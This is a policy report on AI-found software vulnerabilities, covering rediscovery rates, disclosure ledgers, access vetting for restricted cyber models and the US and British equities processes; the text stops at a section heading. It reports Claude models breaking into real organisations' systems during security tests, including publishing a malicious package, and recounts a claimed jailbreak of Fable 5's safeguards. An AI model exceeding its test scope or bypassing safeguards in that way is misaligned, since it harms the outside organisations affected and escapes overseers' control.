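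Carlini and colleagues recommend automatic updates wherever possible. They also suggest that vendors stop holding most security fixes for the next scheduled release. Many vendors hold a fix this way unless attackers are already using the flaw.

### Finding the same flaw twice

Secrecy also fails when someone else finds the flaw independently. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often this happened when people did most of the searching. RAND, an American research organisation, studied a private collection of zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used vendors' records of duplicate reports and estimated rates of up to about 20% a year. A plausible reason for the difference is that a private collection would tend to contain flaws that others had missed.

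If *r* is the chance that someone rediscovers a flaw within a year, the chance that they do so within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*.

If *r* is the yearly chance that someone else rediscovers a flaw, the flaw stays secret for *t* years with probability (1 − *r*)ᵗ. At 5.7% a year, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days (about 0.247 years) is 1.4%, so someone else would find about 72 of 5,000 unpatched flaws. At 20% a year, the chance is 5.4%, or about 268 flaws. In November, Anthropic was waiting for maintainers to fix close to 5,000 reported flaws.

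The formula treats every flaw as equally hard to find. In practice, people find the easy ones first, so for the same yearly rate, more rediscoveries would fall within the first 90 days than the formula predicts. But many people who rediscover a flaw will report it rather than exploit it.

AI tools seem to have considerably raised the rate at which different people find the same bug. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Willy Tarreau on the Linux kernel's security list, which received two or three reports a week about two years ago and five to ten a day in early 2026. Most of the new reports were correct. Two people reporting the same bug had never happened before, and it now happened every day. Because of this experience, the Linux kernel documentation now treats bugs found with AI as public. Linus Torvalds blamed the duplicates on "different people finding the same things with the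 same tools", as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

Bagnall estimated that perhaps a third of valid security bugs in Samba get reported more than once. He didn't say over what period, and his estimate covers only one project. If a third of flaws were rediscovered within 90 days, others would know about 1,667 of the 5,000 by then. At that rate, about 81% would be rediscovered within a year, four times the higher of the two estimates from 2017.

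Duplicate reports may occur simply because many people are searching popular projects. Two experiments tested more directly whether one model finds the same vulnerabilities as another, and their results support different conclusions.

*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested models on 95 published vulnerabilities that AI had originally discovered. Ten less expensive models, each searching four times, together rediscovered 84. Three cheap models found 70 in twelve searches costing $66 in total. Results depended heavily on chance, since one search found on average only 68% of what the same model found in four. Searching with several different models found slightly more flaws than searching repeatedly with the best one. An attacker with several cheap models could therefore probably find most flaws of this kind, though the published details may have been in some models' training data.

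Flaws linked to Mythos were harder to find again. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models three attempts at each of six such flaws, and counted an attempt as successful only if the model identified the flaw's location, its cause, its likely effect and how an attacker could trigger it. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts and found three of the six flaws. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once, and the open-weight model Kimi K2 never did. Six flaws are too few for a reliable rate, and all three models are older than GLM-5.3. TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 has since helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, which Anthropic has also been searching.

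The more often defenders and attackers find the same flaws, the more valuable each fix is, because it is more likely to remove a flaw attackers would otherwise have. Delay also becomes more dangerous, because attackers may find the flaw before it is patched. If the 5,000 flaws in the example above went unpatched for 90 days, others would find 72 of them at RAND's rate, but about 1,670 if they found a third in that time.

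Anthropic could run cheap public models on the code its restricted model has checked, and start by reporting the flaws those models also find. Flaws that only the restricted model can find could more safely wait for a careful review.

### Hints in public announcements

An announcement can help attackers find a flaw even when it doesn't name the vulnerable program. In April, Carlini and colleagues described an unfixed flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart on a shared computer. They withheld the program's name but said it was in production use and written in a memory-safe language, which normally prevents this type of error. They also said the flaw was in one of the unusual places where the language's protection doesn't apply. Few programs fit that description, and those places are a small part of each one's code.

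Hints about an undisclosed flaw are more valuable now than in 2008, when Thomas Dullien guessed Dan Kaminsky's DNS attack. Aisle's tests showed that small, cheap models could recognise serious flaws when given the right piece of code. A clue that narrows the search can therefore partly make up for a weaker model. Even a general claim, such as Anthropic's statement that it had found flaws in every major browser, shows people that the search is worth the money.

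Anthropic didn't fully control when outsiders learned of Mythos. After the company left details about the model in a publicly accessible database, Fortune was the first to report that it existed. Anthropic also had reasons to speak openly, because defenders needed to prepare and outsiders couldn't otherwise have judged its decision to restrict the model.

### The developers' own agents

Restricting who can use a model does not stop it from causing harm while its developer is still testing it. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into outside systems. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one Claude model got into a production database, another published a malicious software package that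 ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, which the company missed when it first searched its records. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models were also running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds for the public, which is normal in such tests. Preventing a repeat depends on isolating the test systems properly and monitoring the models during tests.

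### Proof without details

Anthropic publishes hashes of its reports, which reduces the pressure to release details early. It computes them with SHA-3, a standard hash function. Nobody can practically write a different report with the same hash, so Anthropic can't alter a report later without outsiders noticing.

Anthropic's ledger reveals more at each stage. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer about a flaw, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. After Anthropic sends the report, the ledger also shows the severity ratings and the date of discovery. The project's name and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure window closes. Withdrawn entries stay on the list, so Anthropic can't quietly remove its mistakes.

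Until Anthropic publishes the report behind a hash, the hash is weak evidence because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the file could be empty. The dates also come from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day it computed the hash, so outsiders can be sure only that the report existed by the time its hash became public. If somebody else publishes the same flaw, a hash can show that Anthropic already knew about it, but not whether the other person found it independently or stole it.

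### Controlling access and stored data

Anthropic requires Glasswing partners to meet security conditions before they get a model. The April incident suggests that the same conditions should apply to the developer's contractors, and that knowing a model's address should never be enough to use it. Monitoring has to cover who is using a model as well as what they ask. The group in the April incident was making websites, so a filter for hacking requests would have caught little.

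Monitoring, however, creates another set of sensitive records. By default, Anthropic keeps what users send to Mythos models for 30 days, and those records may describe unfixed flaws. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that a newer system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. Keeping no data leaves less for a thief to take, but it may also make a leak harder to investigate if it is discovered months later.

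Limiting the number of stored findings is harder. Anthropic's policy is to send reports at a pace that maintainers can handle, which avoids overwhelming volunteers but leaves more unreported flaws in the company's files. Sending all the reports at once would only move them to hundreds of inboxes, many of them probably less secure. Anthropic could instead search no more code than people have time to review and repair. That would limit the number of stored findings, but where cheap models find the same flaws, attackers could still discover the ones Anthropic had not looked for.

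## Who decides who counts as a defender

In April 2026 Anthropic chose the recipients of its strongest model largely on its own. By October it was working with the US government to review applications for its least restricted tier.

### How the developers have chosen

*Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes Project Glasswing as invite-only. When Anthropic expanded the programme in June, its criterion was systemic importance. For most partners, this meant that Anthropic estimated a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

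This criterion favours suppliers. A company whose control software runs in thousands of waterworks can meet it, but a waterworks that serves 50,000 people can't. That makes sense while places are scarce, but the criterion measures each organisation separately. Together, two thousand waterworks of that size serve 100 million people, and an attacker with an automated tool could try them all, looking for outdated servers and reused passwords that no supplier will fix. Anthropic's announcement gave no estimates for individual partners, so outsiders can't tell how evenly it applied the criterion.

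OpenAI disclosed less about the first testers of Astra's advanced cyber abilities. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that the company declined to name them and described them only as people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, including the US government and some members of its trusted access programme. Secrecy has a security benefit, since attackers could use a list of testers to choose whose logins to steal. But a company left out can't tell whether OpenAI thought it was less important, thought it was less secure, or didn't think of it.

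Where the rules are unclear, organisations lobby. Axios called the two developers cybersecurity's "kingmakers" in June, after organisations had spent two months pressing Anthropic for access. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives an example. Glasswing at first had no Indian members, and Nasscom, a trade association in India, reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide. The June expansion included organisations in India, though the letter may not have been the reason. Such lobbying can give a developer useful information, but it favours organisations that have an association to write for them.

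In October Anthropic replaced invitations with published requirements. To get Defense Access, the broadest tier, an organisation must verify its identity, describe its security work and confirm that it uses basic protections such as multi-factor authentication. Red Team Access, which allows exploit writing, requires more evidence. An established testing firm needs one item from a list that includes a recognised accreditation and a recent credit for finding a catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm with nothing on that list must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent test report, contract or client reference.

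Under the new rules, a small firm can see what it lacks to qualify, which it couldn't do when access was by invitation. But Anthropic still makes the final decision. A rejected applicant can reapply to Anthropic after seven days, and Anthropic may withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic wrote that it expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake.

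A team that is wrongly classified can lose most of what the model offers for offensive testing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges, all requiring a multi-stage cyber operation. For a user outside the programme, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access they stopped 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access they stopped none, and the model completed 34. These challenges resemble attacks, so the results are a poor guide to how well Defense Access works for routine repairs.

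### The White House and the first expansion

The US government took an interest in Mythos Preview within days of its announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, held talks at the White House on 17 April, while the administration was seeking wider access to the model. Some agencies were already using it, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported four days later that CISA, which helps banks and power plants defend themselves, was not among them.

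By the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to the model, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes this to an anonymous official who spoke to Bloomberg, and gives the reasons as security and a shortage of computing power. The Wall Street Journal also reported the opposition, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). "Compute is not a constraint," an Anthropic spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), adding that the company was talking with the government about bringing in more parties.

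If computing power really was short, the administration had its own reason to keep other customers out, because it wanted to use the model too. On 2 June, Anthropic went ahead with about 150 new organisations, more than twice the number the White House had reportedly opposed. It said it had first worked closely with the government and others for several weeks. Officials therefore seem to have influenced the expansion and may have delayed it, but none of these accounts shows that they had a formal veto or picked any partners.

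CISA got full access about a week later, two months after the first partners did. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reports that the White House still had not set clear parameters for how the agency should use the model.

### The June directive

On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. It left its other models running, so Glasswing's partners could presumably go back to Mythos Preview.

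Export controls normally restrict what leaves a country, but US law can also treat giving a foreigner access to technology inside the country as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model. The government cited national security authorities, but neither Anthropic's statement nor the law firm's analysis identifies a statute or regulation. The Commerce Department later reserved the right to reimpose licensing requirements, so the directive was probably based on its general power to require export licences.

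The government said it was worried that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that a trusted partner, which CNN learned was Amazon, claimed to have found a jailbreak that gave Fable the capabilities of Mythos. If the claim was right, anyone with a public account could have had the capabilities Anthropic was reserving for vetted defenders.

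Anthropic disputed the claim that evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details and officials had supplied only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any trick. Anthropic argued that if every company had to recall models over such narrow jailbreaks, nearly all new releases would stop. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

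Nobody has published the report behind the directive, so outsiders can't tell how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play it down, but its description is at least plausible, because a request to repair code looks much like ordinary programming.

The directive's coverage of Mythos 5 is harder to justify. That model was available only to vetted defenders, and a way to bypass the public version's safeguards was not evidence against those defenders.

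### From approved partners to joint vetting

The government restored Mythos 5 first. In a letter dated 26 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to give it to "certain trusted partners", while Fable 5 stayed barred. Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical systems (Engadget, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). According to Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, they included more than 100 companies and institutions, but it was unclear how officials would select them. Glasswing had about 200 members at the time, some foreign, so many went without access for longer.

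On the same day, OpenAI announced that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, as the administration had asked. OpenAI objected to the arrangement, saying it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". For a few days, officials in Washington were approving the users of both companies' newest models.

Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to do more to find and address security risks, work with the authorities on security protocols for current and future models, and tell the government about malicious activity. A source told the outlet that Anthropic had also added a safeguard against techniques for bypassing Fable 5's protections. If Anthropic broke its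 commitments or circumstances changed, Commerce could bring the licensing requirement back.

Cooperation became routine after that. In August, Anthropic wrote that it was working with its partners in the US government to expand Glasswing. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic and the government now jointly vet each member of the Specialized tier. Existing Glasswing members moved into the tier without a new review for the models they already used, so the joint vetting applies mainly to newcomers. Anthropic sets no target for how long the vetting takes.

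The programme's terms don't name the agency that takes part, specify what happens if it disagrees with Anthropic, or cite any law that requires its involvement. The June agreement to work together on future releases is a likely basis for that involvement. President Trump had also signed an executive order under which developers can give the authorities early access to advanced models, but that framework is voluntary, and early access for officials is different from a say over who else can use the models.

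The government is also a growing customer. On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that verified public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for government work.

### Comparing the possible deciders

So far, developers and the US government have decided who counts as a defender, but others could. In April, Anthropic itself raised the idea of an independent body.

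| Who decides | Knowledge of threats | Accountability | Speed | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model and sees misuse on its own service, but lacks classified intelligence | Weak: applicants can only ask again | Days for simple cases | Sells to the applicants |
| National government | Has intelligence and knows which systems its agencies depend on | Courts and legislatures, though secrecy weakens both | Fast to stop access, often slow to grant it | Wants the model itself and favours its own country |
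| Independent body | Depends on what developers and governments share | Potentially strong, if it publishes reasons and hears appeals | Slow to set up | Low, if neither side controls its funding |
| Sector association | Knows its members' systems well and the model poorly | Mostly to its members | Fast where one already exists | Favours members over outsiders |
| Published criteria open to all | Only as current as the last revision | Strong: applicants can check themselves against the rule | Fast for clear cases | Depends on who writes and applies them |

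Developers' main weakness is their limited view of the threats. IAPS points out that the government has classified intelligence and understands which systems federal work depends on. Yet even with this advantage, the government's own civilian cyber agency, CISA, waited two months for access. It isn't clear whether Anthropic or the administration was responsible for the delay.

In June the government stopped access in less than a day and took 18 days to restore it in full. The Defense Department had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after contract talks over limits on military use of its models broke down. A different department issued the June directive, and there is no evidence that it was retaliation. But when the government doesn't publish its reasons, a company in a dispute with one part of it has little way to show that another part treated it unfairly. Some governments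 also run agencies that attack networks, which gives them another interest in who holds these models.

An independent body could avoid much of this, but it would take time to set up. Open-weight models lag the strongest models by roughly four to seven months, so a body that took half a year to find staff, money and secure offices would have missed most of Mythos Preview's head start. It would be more useful for later models.

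Associations can vet defenders when their members already know one another, as on the linux-distros mailing list, where a known participant must vouch for each applicant. A worldwide list could assess few hospitals or waterworks this way, but a national association of water companies could probably say which members run the most important plants. Relying on associations would not help a volunteer who doesn't belong to one.

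Published criteria limit a decider's discretion but don't eliminate it, because somebody still has to apply them. Impostors can also use the criteria to learn which documents to prepare. Anthropic tries to counter this by preferring evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, to a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile.

The most practical arrangement would probably have developers decide ordinary applications under published criteria, because they are quick, and have an independent body hear appeals, which is a much smaller job than selecting everyone. Governments could nominate defenders that developers overlook. They have the best claim to a direct say in the Specialized tier, where a test that goes wrong could disrupt a power grid or a bank transfer network, but they should name the agency responsible and give rejected applicants a reason. The power to halt a release needs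 a firmer legal basis than the June directive had in public.

### Defenders left out

Small utilities and hospitals can now apply for Defense Access, but the rules suit organisations with security staff. Applicants must currently replace their API keys, which their software uses to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys and will require phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication. These precautions are sensible after the leak in April, and a bank will meet them with little effort, but a waterworks with one computer technician may give up.

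Such organisations would not have to apply for access if they used security products that run Mythos in the background, but a small utility would still need a supplier to build the product and the money to buy it.

Volunteer maintainers can apply as individuals. They need a paid account and government-issued photo identification, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. These identity checks could deter maintainers who publish under a pseudonym. On the cheapest paid plan, Mythos models are available only with usage credits, so a volunteer without a grant may have to pay to check code that other people use for free. Independent researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities can get the same tier as volunteer maintainers, but not the tier that allows exploit writing.

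Large or skilled organisations can also be left out when they most need access. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a test. Forlini reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its response, but the models refused, so it turned to a freely available Chinese model. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, but even that would be too long during an attack, so a company that might need the model has to apply in advance.

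IAPS wants the federal government to fill some of these gaps. A task force led by the White House's cyber and national security offices would identify the systems that matter most. The government would then negotiate agreements with developers to guarantee access to current and future models for priority agencies, contractors and organisations outside the federal government. IAPS wants the agreements to cover cheap models as well as the strongest, because it estimates that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models.

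Hospitals and utilities can't keep stopping their systems to install patches, so IAPS proposes that national laboratories, developers and operators build tools that recommend other protections when patching isn't feasible. An earlier IAPS memo, *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, proposes grants, training and technical help, as well as services that the government would run directly for defenders. It also suggests incentives for developers to support groups that include security researchers.

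These proposals would most help agencies and infrastructure operators, which mainly lack money and staff. They would help volunteer maintainers less, because the newer memo largely leaves open-source code to Glasswing's partners and focuses federal repair work on software the government owns.

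## Agencies that both defend networks and attack them

Some government agencies that could use these models to repair software also attack foreign networks. The National Security Agency (NSA) protects America's military and classified systems and breaks into other countries' systems. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, spies abroad, and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helps hospitals, companies and government departments defend their networks.

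When an agency that both defends and attacks networks finds a flaw in Windows, it can tell Microsoft, which makes everyone who installs the fix safer, including the agency's targets. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to read an adversary's files, which leaves its own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it. An agency that gets a model for defensive work faces this choice with every serious flaw the model finds.

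### The American process

Since 2010 the US government has made these choices through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" are the competing interests that agencies have in a flaw. In November 2017 the White House published the process's charter, which was the government's first public explanation of how it decides, according to The Washington Times (2017).

A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The charter counts a flaw as publicly known once the vendor knows about it, even if nobody else does. Weak settings, misused features and products designed without any security don't count as vulnerabilities.

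The agency that found the flaw submits a description, a list of affected products and a recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. The NSA runs the secretariat, which notifies the other agencies within one business day. Agencies with an interest have five business days to agree or object. If one objects, the agencies have seven business days to seek agreement, and unresolved cases go to the Equities Review Board.

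The board meets monthly. Its members come from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the White House budget office, and the departments of Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. They vote if they can't reach consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to more senior officials.

The board weighs four kinds of interest:

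- For defence, it considers how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do, and whether users would install a fix.
- For intelligence, police and military work, it considers how useful the flaw is and whether another method would do.
- For business, it considers how companies would react if they learned that the government had known.
- For foreign relations, it considers how other countries would react.

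The charter gives no weights, so two boards could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions.

If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency tells the vendor within seven business days where possible. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year. It can also compromise, for example by telling some organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

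The charter has exceptions. Flaws that government researchers intend to disclose quickly can skip the process. Agreements with foreign governments or companies can also limit what officials may disclose, so a firm that sells the government a flaw can forbid officials to tell the vendor of the affected product. The security blog CyberSecPolitics (2020) proposed that the government assure sellers it would keep the flaws it bought secret by default.

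Outsiders can't tell how often agencies keep flaws secret. The first unclassified count, released in early 2025, listed 39 flaws disclosed in 2023, ten of which the agencies had first considered in earlier years. It omitted the number kept secret, so the 39 could have come from 50 submissions or 500. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Kenway and Garcia, 2021) had already criticised the process for deciding which flaws to disclose, saying it lacked accountability, transparency and public trust.

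### The British process

GCHQ published its process for deciding which flaws to disclose a year after the Americans published theirs, and said it doesn't disclose every flaw it finds (GCHQ, 2018). Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, told Infosecurity Magazine (*GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*) that the default was to disclose and that "there has to be a very good reason not to". GCHQ may withhold a flaw if there is an overriding intelligence need, or if disclosure could make the product's users less safe, for example because nobody could fix the flaw.

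A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies and the NCSC considers each flaw first. If they disagree, the case goes to a board that includes other government departments. The NCSC's chief executive heads a committee that oversees the process. As in America, officials review a decision to keep a flaw secret at least once a year. GCHQ exempts flaws in software that its maker no longer supports and flaws that an allied agency has already considered under a similar process.

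The NCSC thus has more formal influence than CISA, America's civilian cyber defence agency, which is represented on the American board only through the Department of Homeland Security. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ. Robert Hannigan, a former head of GCHQ, told The Cipher Brief that the British process has no basis in legislation and involves the rest of government less than the American one. Levy defended the NCSC's place within GCHQ in ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*. He argued that if the NCSC were independent, the spies would still look for flaws, but the NCSC would be less likely to hear about them or have a say in what happened to them.

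Britain also has an outside watchdog, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose office (IPCO) oversees how the spy agencies use their powers. IPCO's *The Equities Process* describes the test for keeping a flaw secret as a clear and overriding national security benefit. As written, that test is stricter than America's open-ended weighing of competing interests.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. When Windows converted a list of file attributes from an old format, it miscalculated the list's size by updating only half of a 32-bit number. It then copied more data than it had set aside space for. An attacker who sent a suitable list could overwrite neighbouring memory and take control of the machine without a password.

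Former officials told The Washington Post, on condition of anonymity, that the NSA used EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a Windows flaw, for more than five years and that it produced extraordinary intelligence. In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May attackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread from machine to machine and encrypt files. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. NotPetya followed in June and also spread through a Windows flaw (Flashpoint, 2017).

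Users had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry, and many didn't. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier, most of those computers would probably have been safe by 2017. But the NSA would have lost a valuable source of intelligence, and nobody outside the government can judge how much harm that intelligence prevented. The board's criteria include how likely an attacker is to discover a flaw, but for EternalBlue the greater danger was that someone would steal the finished exploit, and that danger grew each year the NSA kept it.

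The White House published its charter for using and disclosing security vulnerabilities six months after WannaCry, partly in response to the attack. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) links the demands for openness to the Shadow Brokers' leak.

The NSA doesn't keep every vulnerability it finds secret. In January 2020 it announced that it had found a critical flaw in Windows 10 and reported it to Microsoft. *A role for the vulnerabilities equities process in securing software supply chains* (Loomis and Scott, 2021) says the flaw could have let attackers read encrypted web traffic and disguise malware as legitimate software. The NCSC has also reported a major flaw to Microsoft, according to Lawfare.

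### What is known about Mythos

On 19 April 2026, twelve days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios reported that the NSA was using it, citing two unnamed sources. One said that others in the Defense Department were using it too. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). At the time, the department was arguing in court that Anthropic was a danger to its supply chain. British agencies have said that they have access through AISI.

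CISA didn't get the model until early June. This account also relies on unnamed people, who spoke to Axios in April and to DiMolfetta in June. An Anthropic official said the company had at least briefed CISA on what the model could do by April. If these accounts are right, an agency that attacks networks had the model at least seven weeks before the civilian agency that only defends them.

CISA had also lost more than a third of its staff by April. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, told Axios (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026) that the agency lacked "the bench strength" to advise policymakers as it once had. The staff losses probably also weaken advocacy for disclosure inside the equities process, since CISA has the clearest interest of any agency in getting civilian software fixed.

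In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations, and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt the model. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* reports that one person close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic didn't comment.

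Many outlets repeated the story, but they relied on the same Financial Times report, so they don't confirm one another. They also differ on how far the work had gone. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says that the NSA used Mythos first on its own systems and then to look for flaws in Microsoft's, and that it had begun to explore offensive uses. Nobody has publicly established that the NSA used Mythos in a live attack.

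Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, reported the NSA's director as saying that Mythos had needed only hours to get into nearly all of "our classified systems". The Economist's defence editor later wrote that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood and the work was an authorised test of internal networks. The official also said the testers' authority to use Mythos came from Project Glasswing, so a programme for defenders seems to have supplied at least part of the NSA's access. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), also citing unnamed people, reports that some analysts lost the newer Mythos 5 in June because of the government's export controls, though the NSA may have kept earlier versions.

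On 28 October, CISA official Jay Gazlay said his team had used a frontier model to turn a minor flaw, which could only make a system unavailable, into one that let an attacker run code remotely. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* doesn't name the model.

### Old rules and thousands of flaws

The equities process was built for a small number of valuable flaws. If a panel spent ten minutes on each of the 6,009 open-source findings that outside firms had confirmed for Anthropic by November, it would need about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work. Agencies could save most of that time by disclosing routine flaws automatically and sending the board only those that somebody wants to keep secret. Few would be worth keeping, since most flaws don't lead to a useful attack.

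The yearly review is harder to defend, because an agency that keeps a flaw for a year before reconsidering is assuming that others won't find it. Anthropic and Google are abandoning that assumption. On 16 November, Anthropic announced that it would cut its usual disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the company said that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Project Zero, Google's team that looks for zero-days, will also move to 30 days by 2028.

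Under the charter's wording, a flaw that the NSA finds with Anthropic's model enters the process like any other, because the method of discovery doesn't matter. But the charter excludes flaws the vendor already knows about, and this is now a large gap. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* reports that in April alone Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, and that Microsoft couldn't fix flaws as fast as the model found them. If the NSA also found one of those flaws, it could, without asking the board, exploit it until the patch came out. The exclusion matters more when thousands of reported flaws wait months for a fix than it did when vendors fixed known flaws quickly. The model can also break into networks through poor settings and reused passwords, which the charter doesn't cover.

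In September, Michael Daniel proposed going beyond the present process. *After the Flood* (2026), which he wrote with the cyber policy scholar Jason Healey, argues that the large number of vulnerabilities discovered by AI requires the United States to change how it keeps flaws for offensive operations.

On 14 July the administration announced Gold Eagle, a separate programme for getting AI-discovered flaws fixed. It collects the flaws from companies and agencies, checks them, removes duplicates and passes them to vendors. CISA runs it with the Treasury and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Gazlay said it was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases. Experts who spoke to Geller for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's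 promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Gold Eagle could handle the volume that the equities board can't, but a company that reports a flaw there is also telling a department that attacks networks about it. SecurityWeek reports that in Britain, flaws outsiders submit to the NCSC stay outside the equities process, so GCHQ can't use that process to keep them secret. Gold Eagle needs an equally clear rule for the flaws companies report to it.

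### Whether to give these agencies early access

Agencies such as the NSA have knowledge that other defenders lack because they watch foreign attackers. They may know which flaws those attackers already use, which helps in deciding what to fix first. In August, after researchers found flaws in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, the NSA issued a warning as people around the world worked to patch them. The NSA can also test classified networks that no outside company may enter, and which run much of the same software as other networks. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports, citing a public statement by the director of national intelligence, that an internal NSA communications system failed in November while the agency was patching a flaw that researchers had found with heavy use of AI.

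Leaving the NSA out also would not stop it from attacking networks. It has its own experts and could buy or build other tools, and foreign agencies will do the same.

The main objection to giving such an agency early access is that it could keep the flaws it finds secret. Patching may increase that temptation. *Anthropic Mythos*, an opinion article The Cipher Brief published in April 2026, predicts that patching will close flaws intelligence agencies have relied on for years, and that they will race to find new ones with AI. But a secret flaw is worth less if Microsoft is searching the same code with the same model, because Microsoft may find and fix it within weeks. When flaws are easy to find, agencies therefore have more to choose from but less reason to protect any particular one.

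Foreign defenders, such as power companies, may hesitate to join a programme that also supplies American spies. WannaCry gave even a close ally reason to worry, because the attack used an exploit the NSA had built and shut down work in British hospitals. An agency's promise to use the model only for defence won't settle such doubts if nobody outside the agency can check it.

### Possible conditions

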